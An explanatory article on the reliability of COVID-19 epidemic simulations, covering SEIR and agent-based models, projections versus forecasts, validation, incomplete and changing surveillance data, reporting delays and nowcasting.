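# Reliability of COVID-19 epidemic simulations: data quality, timeliness, parameter choice and validation

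## What an epidemic simulation is and what it means to trust one

An epidemic simulation is a computer model of how an infection spreads through a population. Researchers supply a starting number of infections, figures describing the disease and assumptions about how people mix, and the program computes the resulting infections, hospital admissions and deaths. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used such models to anticipate demand for hospital beds, compare possible restrictions and plan how to lift them.

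On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour. The figures prompted both governments to change course quickly, according to Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* (2020). British ministers had little to check the figures against because the country had few tests and weak surveillance. By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. Ministers therefore had to judge how far a decision affecting the whole country should rest on this projection, which depends on how the modellers produced it and what kind of statement it is.

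### The SEIR model

A compartmental model divides a population into groups and computes the flows between them. The SEIR model, which many COVID-19 researchers used or extended, has four: susceptible people (S), who can catch the virus; exposed people (E), who carry it but cannot yet pass it on; infectious people (I); and recovered people (R), whom the model treats as immune. Four equations give the daily rate of change of each group:

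$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}$$

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \sigma E$$

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I$$

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

Here N is the total population, S + E + I + R. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. Since only a fraction S/N of the people they meet are susceptible, one infectious person causes βS/N infections a day, and I infectious people cause βSI/N. Exposed people become infectious at rate σ, so the average latent period is 1/σ. Infectious people recover at rate γ, so the average infectious period is 1/γ. Notation varies slightly between papers. *Some Challenges in Monitoring Epidemics* (2021) includes the factor 1/N in the transmission constant, and *Modeling complex systems* (2021) uses fractions of the population instead of head counts.

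The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and no measures are in place. In this model it is the daily rate times the number of days, R0 = β/γ. Adding the equations for E and I shows what it does:

$$\frac{d(E+I)}{dt} = \gamma I\left(R_0\frac{S}{N} - 1\right)$$

The number of people carrying the virus grows as long as the effective reproduction number R, which equals R0 × S/N, exceeds 1. R can fall below 1 because infections have left too few people susceptible, or because people have cut their contacts, which lowers β. The difference matters for policy because, as Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) point out in *Wrong but Useful*, lower contact rates slow the spread without reducing the number of people at risk, so the epidemic can return when contacts increase again.

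R0 is not something anyone observes directly. What surveillance offers early on is a growth rate, r, the daily exponential rate at which infections rise, or equivalently a doubling time, ln(2)/r. Getting from one to the other takes a model. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, S/N is close to 1 and both E and I grow in proportion to e^(rt). Putting that into the second and third equations gives (r + σ)(r + γ) = βσ, and dividing by σγ gives

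$$R_0 = \left(1 + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)\left(1 + \frac{r}{\gamma}\right)$$

which is the relation in *The approximately universal shapes of epidemic curves in the Susceptible-Exposed-Infectious-Recovered (SEIR) model* (2020). Suppose infections double every five days, so that r is about 0.139 per day, and suppose a latent period of three days and an infectious period of four. Then R0 is about 2.2. Now drop the exposed group, which turns SEIR into the simpler SIR model, and let people be infectious for all seven days. The same doubling time now gives an R0 of about 2.0. Nothing about the data has changed. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Infectious Disease Mechanistic Models* (2021) makes the general point that calculations of both quantities depend on the structure of the model.

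The growth rate and R0 are linked by the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. In the SEIR model, its average is 1/σ + 1/γ, which is seven days in the example. For a given growth rate, a longer interval means a higher R0, because fewer generations fit into each doubling time and each must multiply infections by more. *Preliminary prediction of the basic reproduction number of the Wuhan novel coronavirus* (2020) used this method within weeks of the outbreak, combining an early growth rate with assumed exposed and infectious periods.

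The four equations stop at recovery. To estimate deaths, modellers multiply infections by the infection fatality ratio (IFR), the share of all infected people, detected or not, who die of the infection, and allow for the delay between infection and death. An error in the IFR changes estimated deaths by the same proportion. With 50 million infections, an IFR of 1% gives 500,000 deaths and an IFR of 0.5% gives 250,000. Errors in the growth rate, r, are worse because they compound. If modellers overstate r by 0.03 per day, simulated infections are about 2.5 times too high after 30 days of unchecked growth.

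### Agent-based and statistical models

The basic SEIR model treats everybody as alike and equally likely to meet. An agent-based model, also called an individual-based model, follows people one by one. Modellers typically create an artificial population from census data, place each simulated person in a household and perhaps a school or workplace, and then move forward in small time steps, using random draws to determine who infects whom. Ferguson and colleagues used a model of this type, now known as CovidSim. A modeller can represent a school closure directly by removing contacts at school and adding some at home, whereas the user of a basic SEIR model has to guess the closure's overall effect on β. However, an agent-based model needs a long list of inputs, many of which nobody has measured. Two runs with identical inputs also differ by chance, so a modeller can conclude little from a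 single run.

A purely statistical model fits a curve to past counts and extends it, by regression, machine learning or some other method, without representing how infection spreads. Holmdahl and Buckee cite the original model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research institute, whose modellers took the shape of the epidemic curve from outbreaks in China and Italy and applied it elsewhere. Such a model can forecast well for a week or a few weeks, because many of the infections behind hospital admissions in that period have already happened. But it doesn't represent contacts or immunity, so it gives no sound basis for judging what a lockdown would do or whether a second wave will follow. Models that do represent transmission are called mechanistic, and hybrids of the two types are common.

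### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast is a statement of what its makers expect to happen. A scenario projection is a statement of what would happen if specified conditions held. Write y for the outcome, say total deaths, and x for the conditions, such as the restrictions in force. A scenario projection then gives P(y | x), the probability of each outcome under one set of conditions. A forecast gives P(y), and to get there the forecaster also needs to know how likely each set of conditions is:

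$$P(y) = \sum_i P(y \mid x_i)\,P(x_i)$$

Those last probabilities are hard to estimate because they concern what governments will order and how people will respond. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* explains that scenario projections do not usually include them. For the same reason, forecasters tend to keep to short horizons, while scenario modellers look months ahead by assuming a set of conditions. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* adds that there is no sharp boundary between the two practices.

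The figure of 510,000 deaths was a projection for a scenario that its authors called unlikely. Britain then went into lockdown, so the actual deaths occurred under different conditions, and a different total does not by itself count against the model. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) sets out how to separate the part of such a gap that comes from the difference between assumed and actual conditions from the part that comes from the model's own error. To isolate the error, researchers need the model's projection for the conditions that actually occurred, which may mean running the model again afterwards.

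In practice, people used these terms inconsistently. SPI-M-O, the group of academic modellers advising the British government, published extrapolations of current trends that left out future changes in policy and behaviour. It called them projections, and its *Medium-term projections explainer, 31 October 2020* (2020) states that they "are not forecasts or predictions". In a talk summarised in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London complained that people call projections, scenarios and estimates of the present all "forecasts". Officials did this too, with early requests to the modellers concentrating on predicting the future, according to *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an independent report on the British government's website.

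Excusing every failed number as "only a scenario" is also risky, because no evidence could then count against a model. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* notes that projections are much harder than forecasts to assess fairly. This is still possible if the assumed conditions were close to the real ones, or if someone can rerun the model with the real conditions.

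### Verification, calibration and validation

Engineers who simulate medical implants face a similar problem of trust, and their regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has developed terms for discussing it. In a webinar on the agency's guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan distinguished three activities that people often treat as one.

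Verification means checking whether the code does what its programmers intended. It covers programming mistakes and numerical error, which arises because a computer solves equations like those above in finite steps. With the five-day doubling time used earlier, infections should grow 64-fold in 30 days, but a program that advances the equations by the crudest method, in one-day steps, gives about 49-fold. Finding this error takes mathematics but no epidemic data, so a fully verified program can still describe COVID-19 poorly.

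Calibration, a normal part of building a model, means adjusting parameter values until the output matches observed data. A good fit is weak evidence for the model, because the modellers chose the values to produce it. A model with enough adjustable parameters can match a month of death counts even if its assumptions about how the disease spreads are wrong.

Validation means comparing a model's output with real data that the modellers did not use to build or calibrate it. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) warns that a model with the wrong structure can still make accurate short-term predictions, and that the error may only show when policy changes. In *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*, James, Salomon and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can validate every outcome of interest, since otherwise there would be no need for a model.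 They therefore advise suspicion towards any blanket claim that a model is "valid". For mechanistic models, they suggest checking the parts as a partial remedy. Even when no data exist on next winter's deaths, researchers can compare a model's latent period or course of disease with outside measurements.

Decision-makers need to judge whether a simulation is credible. FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* defines credibility as trust, based on all available evidence, in a model's predictive capability. *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models* (Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan, 2023) applies this definition to epidemic models. The FDA ties that trust to a stated purpose, called the context of use. Suppose a simulation shows demand for intensive care at ten times the available beds. Even if that estimate is wrong by a factor of three,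 hospitals will still not cope if nothing changes. The same error would make the simulation useless for deciding how many ventilators one city should order. A model also needs stronger evidence when the risk of using it is higher. In the FDA's scheme, that risk depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model relative to other evidence and on how bad a wrong decision would be. In March 2020 a wrong decision in either direction could be very bad, so ministers could reduce the risk only by using other evidence alongside the model.

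### Three kinds of uncertainty

The output of a simulation depends on three things, and any one can be wrong even when the other two are right. One is the values of its parameters, such as the latent period, the IFR and the share of people who comply with a rule. Modellers can explore parameter uncertainty by running the model many times with different values.

Structural uncertainty concerns a model's equations or rules, such as whether they include households or fading immunity. Varying the inputs cannot reveal a mechanism missing from the code. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* explains that finding one requires comparing the model with independent observations or other models. Early data may not help much. *Modeling complex systems* shows that an SIR model can have the same initial growth rate and R0 as any SEIR model, so a rising curve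 of infections fits either.

Scenario uncertainty is uncertainty about the conditions under which the model runs, such as which measures are in force, when they begin and how many infections there are at the start. Better knowledge of the virus does little to reduce the part that depends on future political decisions. Agent-based models add random variation between runs, which modellers can measure fairly easily by repeating the runs.

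Published ranges seldom cover every source of uncertainty. Holmdahl and Buckee warn that a graph usually shows only one kind, which can make readers too confident in the result. A narrow band around a curve may reflect only chance variation between runs of one model, with one set of parameter values, in one scenario.

### From surveillance data to a tested result

Epidemic simulations depend on surveillance data, which record only some infections. The share recorded, called ascertainment, changes with the supply of tests and the rules on who may have one. Suppose a country doubles its testing within a week and recorded cases double too, while infections hold steady. An analyst who takes the counts at face value would infer a seven-day doubling time. With the latent and infectious periods used earlier, the SEIR relation converts that into a reproduction number of 1.8 when the true value is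 1, even though the code and arithmetic are correct. Reporting delays also distort the counts, because the latest days always look too low until the remaining reports come in.

Modellers then need parameter values. They take some from studies of other places, such as a fatality ratio from China applied to Britain, and estimate others from the first weeks of local data, which many combinations of values may fit equally well. They also choose which influences on transmission to include in the model, such as age, season or people's growing caution as deaths rise. The computer then produces a curve, and researchers can vary the inputs to measure how much of the accumulated uncertainty carries through to it. The last step is to compare the curve with what happened. Because deaths trail infections by weeks, a government that waits for this comparison before acting lets the epidemic grow in the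 meantime. If infections double every five days, they increase 16-fold in 20 days.

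## How completely surveillance data record infections

An infected person appears in a country's case count only after several steps, and some people are missed at each one. They usually have to develop symptoms, seek help and get a test. The test then has to come back positive, the patient has to fit the official definition of a case, and someone has to enter the result in the right database.

Many infections go unrecorded because they cause no symptoms. When researchers tested the population of Vo, a small town in northern Italy, 42.5% of the infected people had no symptoms. *Inferring True COVID19 Infection Rates From Deaths* (McCulloh, Kiernan and Kent, 2020) uses this figure in its estimates. *Modeling the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Manout, El-Megzari and Ciari, 2020) cites a review of several studies with a much lower average, 16%, and a range from 6% to 41%. Some people who do fall ill don't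 see a doctor, either because their symptoms are mild or because they fear catching the virus at a clinic. Those who do may not be tested if tests are scarce and reserved for the sickest patients. A test can also miss the virus or, occasionally, give a positive result for someone who never had it.

The losses at each step compound. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60% of infected people develop symptoms, half of those seek help, half of those get a test, the test detects 80% of the infections, and 95% of the positive results reach the database. Surveillance then records about 11% of infections, even though each step retains at least half of them.

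### What a changing share does to the growth rate

Write i(t) for the number of new infections on day t and p(t) for ascertainment, the share of them that surveillance records. Leaving reporting delays aside, the number of recorded cases is

$$C(t) = p(t)\,i(t)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating gives the growth rates:

$$\frac{d\ln C}{dt} = \frac{d\ln i}{dt} + \frac{d\ln p}{dt} = r + \frac{d\ln p}{dt}$$

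The apparent growth rate is the true rate, r, plus the rate at which ln p(t) changes, where p(t) is the fraction of infections that surveillance finds. If surveillance always finds 10% of infections, the last term is zero, so case counts give the right doubling time even though they are ten times too low. If that fraction changes over time, the growth rate is wrong too.

Suppose infections double every three days, so that the growth rate r is 0.231 per day, while laboratories fall behind and ascertainment halves every six days, which contributes −0.116. Recorded cases then grow at 0.116 per day and double every six days. After 12 days, infections have risen 16-fold but recorded cases only fourfold. With the latent period of three days and infectious period of four days from the earlier SEIR example, an analyst would calculate an R0 of 2.0 when the true value is 3.3. If laboratories can confirm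 only a fixed number of infections a day and have reached that limit, the curve of recorded cases is flat however fast the virus is spreading.

Case counts give an analyst only the sum of the two terms. Splitting it takes some other information about testing or about infections.

A data-processing error in England kept 15,841 positive results from between 25 September and 2 October 2020 out of the daily figures, according to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020). Fetzer and Graeber explain in *Does Contact Tracing Work?* that the records exceeded the row limit of an Excel spreadsheet, which cut off the rest. They put the loss at around 15 to 20% of all cases. Over 75% of the missing cases fell in the most recent days, the biostatistician Sheila Bird noted in comments published by the Science Media Centre. The official total for 2 October was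 6,968 but should have included another 4,786, according to Times & Star's *Glitch meant almost 16,000 Covid-19 cases went unreported*, so the published figure was about 59% of the correct one. Had the recorded share fallen steadily from 100% to 59% over a week, the apparent growth rate would have been 0.075 per day too low, enough to make an epidemic that doubles every nine days look flat. Adding the backlog to the totals for 3 and 4 October then made reported cases jump.

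This error was easy to repair because the lost results had specimen dates, so analysts could assign them to the correct days. An official letter published by the UK Parliament reported that the Chief Medical Officer's assessment of the disease had "not substantially changed". But the results also did not reach contact tracers on time, so the error may have affected the epidemic as well as the data. Fetzer and Graeber used the error to study how well contact tracing works.

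### China's seven case definitions

Searching existing files would not recover most unrecorded infections. China's early case definitions, the criteria a patient must meet to be counted, excluded many infections. The National Health Commission issued seven versions between 15 January and 3 March 2020.

Under version 1 of China's case definition, a confirmed case needed a link to Wuhan or a wet market there, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia and a genome sequence closely matching the new virus. Version 2 allowed confirmation by a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, and dropped the requirement that antibiotics had failed. Version 4 allowed links to other affected areas and required fewer clinical signs. Version 5 allowed doctors in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, to diagnose patients from their symptoms and a chest scan, without laboratory confirmation. The change on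 12 February added more than 15,000 cases in one day, according to *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases*.

Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, estimated how much each change in definition affected the share of infections recorded. They fitted an exponential growth curve to confirmed cases by date of first symptoms, allowing the growth rate to change once, when Wuhan locked down on 23 January. They assumed that each new definition multiplied the recorded share by the same factor throughout the country, and estimated this factor as 7.1 for the change from version 1 to version 2, 2.8 for the change to version 4 and 4.2 for the change to version 5. (Version 3 didn't change the criteria for counting a case.) The product of these factors is more than 80. They estimated that if version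 5 had applied from the start, with enough tests, China would have confirmed 232,000 cases by 20 February (95% interval 161,000 to 359,000), compared with the 55,508 it reported.

The effect on growth before the lockdown was just as large:

| Estimate before 23 January 2020 | Ignoring the changes | Allowing for them |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per day | 0.15–0.19 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Doubling time in days | 3.6–4.5 | 7.0–8.7 |
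| R0, with an average generation interval of 7.5 days | 2.8–3.5 | 1.8–2.0 |

The ranges cover three regions: Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of mainland China. A modeller who carried forward an excess of 0.08 per day would simulate about 11 times too many infections after 30 days of unchecked growth.

It is less clear how far to trust the correction. The counts combine true growth with changes in the share of infections recorded, and Tsang and colleagues could separate the two only by assuming that infections grew at a steady rate and that the recorded share changed around the dates of the new rules. Testing capacity was expanding in the same weeks, so their correction factors probably include some of its effect. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* corrected only for the surge of 12 February and judged the other changes relatively minor, partly because the counts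 did not move abruptly when new versions of the rules came out. That seems a weak reason. Tsang and colleagues estimated that an average of 8.6 days passed between a patient's first symptoms and the report, so the effect of a new rule would appear gradually and, when counts were already rising, would look like more growth.

Other modellers dealt with the February surge manually. According to *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China*, most earlier work on China stopped before 13 February to avoid it. The paper instead sets one parameter to a special value for Wuhan on that day, which ensures that its simulation reproduces the surge well.

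The same bias can arise without a change of definition. Tsang and colleagues cite the United States, where testing rose from fewer than 300 people a day to more than 10,000 between late February and early March 2020. Recorded cases rose rapidly over the same period.

### When the recorded share is low but steady

Under-recording at a constant rate does not change the measured growth rate, but it can make a simulated epidemic peak too late. This happens when a modeller treats recorded cases as all infections and so starts the epidemic too small. If the true number of infections is k times the assumed number and the growth rate is r, the delay is roughly ln(k)/r. For a tenfold undercount and a doubling time of five days, that is about 17 days. McCulloh and colleagues give a delay of 46 days for a tenfold undercount in an SIR model. However, their stated transmission rate of 0.5 and recovery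 period of five days imply growth of 0.3 per day and a delay of only about eight days. They are right that the undercount delays the peak, but the 46-day figure looks like a mistake.

Incomplete surveillance distorts estimates of severity more than estimates of timing, because hospitals record critically ill patients but miss many people with mild symptoms. If 10 of 1,000 infections become critical, the true risk is 1%. If surveillance records all 10 critical cases but only a tenth of the others, the estimated risk is about 9%.

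Manout and colleagues tested how under-recording infections affects a full simulation. They used an agent-based model called EPISIM to simulate an epidemic in an artificial population of about 90,000, based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and treated the result as the truth. They then removed some infections from the records, keeping 90% of seriously ill patients and 95% of critical ones but varying the share of milder infections from 90% down to 10%. They recalibrated the model to the remaining records and continued the simulation. When only 10% of milder infections were recorded, the model overestimated peak infections nearly threefold, the peak number of seriously ill patients ninefold and the peak number of critical patients more than a hundredfold.

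The hundredfold figure is hard to carry over to real models. Even with 90% of milder infections recorded, the model overestimated peak infections by a factor of two and critical cases by a factor of three, which suggests that part of the error came from the calibration. Manout and colleagues tried only 20 values of the transmission parameter and scored the fit with a measure that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. They acknowledge that this measure contributed to the result. But the basic mechanism doesn't depend on these choices, because any model that divides well-recorded severe cases by poorly recorded infections will project too many severe cases.

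### Estimating the infections that testing missed

Modellers can include undetected infections in the simulation. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes versions of the SEIR model with an extra group, U, for infected people whom surveillance never finds. These people still infect others, so modellers have to decide how many there are and how contagious they are.

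Li, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, estimated both numbers for China. Their model linked 375 cities using travel data from 2018, shifted to match the 2020 Lunar New Year. It assumed that undocumented infections spread the virus at a fraction of the rate of documented ones. A statistical filter adjusted six parameters until simulated cases matched the reported ones in each city. In data from a single city, many undocumented but barely contagious infections can look much like a few highly contagious ones. Li and colleagues say they could distinguish these possibilities because they used data from many cities and the travel between them.

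Surveillance recorded an estimated 14% of infections between 10 and 23 January 2020 (95% interval 10 to 18%). Undocumented infections were about 55% as contagious as documented ones. After 23 January, as testing expanded and people became more alert, the recorded share rose to about 65%. If a rise of that size took two weeks, it would add 0.11 per day to the apparent growth rate, and an epidemic halving every six days would look almost flat.

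Before using real data, Li and colleagues checked that their method could recover the right values from artificial outbreaks. The same model had generated those outbreaks, so the check shows that the method works if the model is right. Infection rates among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan gave better, outside support because they agreed with the estimate. Li and colleagues advise caution about the figures for after 23 January because behaviour and control measures were changing so quickly.

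Other models gave very different totals for the same weeks. Li and colleagues estimated about 13,000 new infections in Wuhan between 10 and 23 January, with an interval from roughly 3,000 to 23,000. A study that Guan and colleagues review put the cumulative total for Greater Wuhan at 75,815 by 25 January, when the authorities had reported 572, or under 1% of that estimate. Some of those infections were too recent to have reached the counts, but much of the gap reflects real disagreement between models about how large the epidemic was.

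Antibody surveys measure infections more directly, because most infected people develop antibodies that a blood test can detect afterwards, whether or not they felt ill or saw a doctor. Havers and colleagues (2020) tested leftover blood samples from 10 places in the United States between 23 March and 12 May 2020. The estimated share of people with antibodies ranged from 1.0% to 6.9%, and estimated infections were 6 to 24 times the reported cases, according to the Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's *Seroprevalence of Antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 in 10 Sites in the United States*. The estimated share of infections that were reported therefore ranged from about 4% in one place to 17% in another, so multiplying every region's cases by a single national factor would have given badly wrong estimates for some regions.

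These surveys have errors of their own. If a test wrongly flags 1% of uninfected people, a survey of a town the virus has never reached will find antibodies in 1% of people, the same as the lowest of the 10 estimates, unless researchers correct for the error. Leftover samples come from people who had blood taken for some other reason, and they may differ from everyone else, especially during a lockdown. Antibodies also fade. In a study described in CIDRAP's *Less than 10% of Americans had COVID by September, study finds*, 28% of health workers who had tested positive for antibodies no longer did so 60 days later. *Estimated SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence in the US as of September 2020* (Bajema, Wiegand and colleagues, 2020) reports a later and larger survey of 177,919 leftover samples, which found antibodies in fewer than 10% of people in 42 of 49 jurisdictions. Because antibodies fade, some people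 infected in the spring would have tested negative by September.

In Mali, routine records missed nearly all infections. *Rapidly increasing SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and limited clinical disease in three Malian communities* followed 2,672 people, half of them aged 14 or younger. An estimated 10.9% had antibodies between July and October 2020, and 54.7% did by the turn of the year. When they joined the study, no participants reported that they or anyone in their household had ever been diagnosed with COVID-19, so a model calibrated to diagnoses there would have had no cases to fit.

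Even when surveys exist, modellers have to choose a figure for the share of infections that go undocumented. *Significant relaxation of SARS-CoV-2-targeted non-pharmaceutical interventions may result in profound mortality* cites published estimates of 40 to 95% and uses 75% for New York State. For a given number of cases, the high end of that range implies 12 times as many infections as the low end. The local evidence it cites, antibodies in roughly 10 to 20% of people when about 2% had tested positive, points to 80 to 90% undocumented, which is higher than the figure it uses.

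### What each kind of data leaves out

Modellers can also calibrate a simulation to records other than cases, such as hospital admissions or deaths. The same observation equation applies, but p(t) is then the share of infections that lead to that outcome.

| Data source | What it misses | What can distort the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | People with no symptoms, no test or no match to the definition | Test supply, testing rules, willingness to seek help |
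| Hospital admissions | Nearly all mild infections | Age of the infected, bed shortages, vaccination |
| Deaths | Infections that people survive, and deaths put down to other causes | Age of the infected, treatment, certification rules |
| Antibody surveys | Very recent infections and those whose antibodies have faded | Time since infection, who gives blood, vaccination |
| Random-sample swab surveys | People who refuse, and those living outside ordinary households | Falling response rates |
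| Wastewater | Buildings with no sewer connection, and who is infected | Rainfall, amount of virus each person sheds |

Many modellers preferred deaths to cases because they considered a death hard to overlook. A team at the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which projected the epidemic in 83 countries, calibrated its models to reported deaths and approximate infections (Broadway, Schwartz-Watjen and colleagues, 2021, *Operational Considerations in Global Health Modeling*). McCulloh and colleagues used deaths to estimate infections in New York State. They divided daily deaths by an infection fatality ratio from earlier studies and shifted the result back to the likely dates of infection. They estimated that about 11% of the population had been infected by early May 2020, compared with 1.8% who had a confirmed infection. A state survey of 15,000 people at grocery stores and community centres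 had found antibodies in 12.3%.

The agreement is encouraging but looser than it looks, because the range around the 11% runs from 4 to 29%. Deaths are also recorded imperfectly, and McCulloh and colleagues assume only that the recorded number is within 50% of the true one. They also call case counts "useless" for following trends in infection, which is a stronger claim than their results support. In Germany, where testing was more thorough, recorded cases came close to their estimate of symptomatic infections and peaked at about the same time.

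Hospital admissions depend much less than case counts on the supply of tests, but they can still give a misleading picture of infection trends when the virus moves between age groups. If it spreads from students to their grandparents, admissions rise even if total infections stay the same.

A random-sample survey avoids most of these problems by swabbing people whether or not they feel ill. Britain's Office for National Statistics began one in April 2020, visiting randomly chosen private households, but this was too late to inform the decisions made in March. Such surveys are also imprecise when infection is rare. If one person in 1,000 is infected, 10,000 swabs find about 10 positives, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 18. The surveys count everyone carrying the virus at the time, some of whom may have caught it days or weeks before.

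Wastewater testing needs no cooperation from patients, since infected people shed viral material whether or not they see a doctor. It can show whether infections in a city are rising or falling, but it is a poor measure of how many people are infected, because the amount each person sheds varies widely.

Several of these sources have since shrunk or ended. The British household survey stopped in March 2023. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped tracking national case counts that May, when the public health emergency ended. American hospitals did not have to report COVID-19 admissions to the federal government from May 2024 until a new rule restored the requirement that November. Home testing has further reduced the share of infections recorded, because the results rarely reach any database. Case curves from these later years are therefore not comparable with those from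 2021, and tracking infections has to rely more on wastewater data.

### Missing ages, places and contacts

Even a complete count of infections can lack the detail a model needs. *The role of models in the covid-19 pandemic* reports that Israel's daily infection numbers were for a long time available only for the whole country and without ages. Age matters for predicting demand for hospital beds, because 1,000 infections among people in their seventies require far more beds than the same number among people in their twenties.

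National totals can also hide a growing local outbreak. Suppose one region has 900 cases a week, halving weekly, and another has 100, doubling weekly. The national total falls from 1,000 to 650 to 625, as if the epidemic were ending, then rises above 900 the following week.

Writing separate equations for each age group or region increases the number of quantities a modeller must measure. The age-structured SEIR model that Guan and colleagues describe has a transmission rate from each group to each group, including itself, so 10 age groups need 100 rates. Modellers cannot estimate these rates from national case totals alone. Israeli modellers used social contact data from before the pandemic, and then had to judge whether the proportions of contact between age groups stayed the same when people were avoiding each other.

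Israeli data came from hospitals, health funds, the airport and several government bodies, and legal restrictions limited how far modellers could combine them. Hospitals and the Ministry of Health did not always agree on which patients counted as "severely ill", so a change of definition could be mistaken for a change in the disease. The records also generally lacked the day of exposure, which some models needed to estimate the time from infection to illness.

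## Delays between infection and report

Recorded infections reach the counts late, so a simulation calibrated to today's figures describes the epidemic as it was a week or two ago. The delay includes the incubation period (the time between infection and symptoms), the days before the patient gets a test or goes to hospital, the wait for the result, and the time an authority takes to publish it.

Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated an average incubation period of 4.9 days from a worldwide list of early cases. The average time from first symptoms to hospital admission was 5.1 days in Britain, 4.4 in Hong Kong and 2.6 in Singapore. From 13 March 2020, the British authorities told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested only those who later needed hospital care, so the delay before a test included both stages, or about 10 days on average.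 John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who advised the government, put the whole delay, including testing and reporting, at 12 days.

Early estimates of these delays are likely to be too short. Three weeks into an outbreak, the data cannot include anyone who waited four weeks for hospital admission. In a growing epidemic, most infections are also recent, so many of the people with long delays are not yet in the data. Pellis and colleagues made their own estimates because none of the published estimates they list had corrected for both problems.

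### From infections to reported cases

The delay varies from person to person, so modellers describe it with a distribution. Let u_s be the share of recorded infections that enter the counts s days after infection. The number of cases reported on day t is then

$$C(t) = p\sum_{s=0}^{m} u_s\, i(t-s)$$

Here i(t) is the number of new infections on day t, m is the longest possible delay, and p is ascertainment, which is held constant for now. A sum of this form is called a convolution. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) uses a convolution to forecast COVID-19 cases in winter 2025, with an average of 6.3 days from infection to report and a maximum of 25.

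Suppose a quarter of reports arrive 9 days after infection, half after 12 days and a quarter after 15. Infections are steady at 1,000 a day, surveillance records a tenth of them, and a lockdown then cuts infections to 200 a day overnight. Reported cases stay at 100 a day until day 9 after the lockdown, when they fall to 80. They then fall to 40 on day 12 and 20 on day 15. An analyst would see a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop, and might well attribute some of it to a measure introduced later.

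If infections are growing exponentially at rate r, then i(t − s) equals i(t)e^(−rs), and the equation becomes

$$C(t) = p\,i(t)\sum_{s=0}^{m} u_s e^{-rs}$$

The sum no longer depends on t, so reported cases grow at the same rate as infections. A stable delay makes the epidemic look smaller than it is without changing its apparent doubling time. If the delay lengthens, growth looks slower than it is.

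### Right truncation and nowcasting

Analysts often count hospital admissions by the day they happened, since a backlog published all at once would otherwise look like a surge. Counts for the most recent days are then too low because some admissions have not yet been reported, a problem called right truncation. A nowcast estimates the number of unreported admissions.

The made-up table below shows what a hospital system knows on Saturday evening, when every report arrives within three days.

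| Day of admission | Known the same day | After 1 day | After 2 days | After 3 days | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 42 | 72 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Tuesday | 48 | 86 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| Wednesday | 58 | 100 | 130 | 143 | 143 |
| Thursday | 70 | 122 | 164 | | 180 |
| Friday | 82 | 145 | | | 207 |
| Saturday | 98 | | | | 245 |

The latest counts for Monday to Saturday are 100, 120, 143, 164, 145 and 98, so the epidemic appears to have peaked on Thursday. To correct for late reports, the analyst calculates how much the counts usually grow as reports come in. The combined count for Monday to Wednesday rose from 330 after two days to 363 after three, a factor of 1.1. The count for Monday to Thursday rose from 380 after one day to 494 after two, a factor of 1.3. The count for Monday to Friday rose from 300 on the same day to 525 a day later, a factor of 1.75.

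Thursday's count of 164 already includes two days of reports and needs only the factor of 1.1, so its nowcast is 180. Friday's nowcast is 145 × 1.3 × 1.1, or 207, and Saturday's is 98 × 1.75 × 1.3 × 1.1, or 245. Admissions are in fact still rising by about 20% a day.

The nowcast is reliable only if reports keep arriving at the usual speed. Suppose the true figure for Saturday is 245, but overworked staff enter only 30% of admissions the same day instead of the usual 40%. The table would then show 74 for Saturday and the nowcast would be 185, below Friday's 207, so the corrected data would again show a false peak.

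### How well nowcasts worked in Germany

*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) tested eight nowcasting methods in real time. Separate teams ran them daily from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, and the organisers registered most of the scoring rules in advance. One team used a multiplication method much like the one above.

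The teams estimated Germany's seven-day hospitalisation rate per 100,000 people. Germany counted each patient under the day a health authority registered the positive test, even if the patient entered hospital a week later. The figure first published for a given day therefore included only 50 to 60% of the patients it would eventually cover. That share rose to about 85% after two weeks, and the figure still needed corrections of more than 3% after 70 days.

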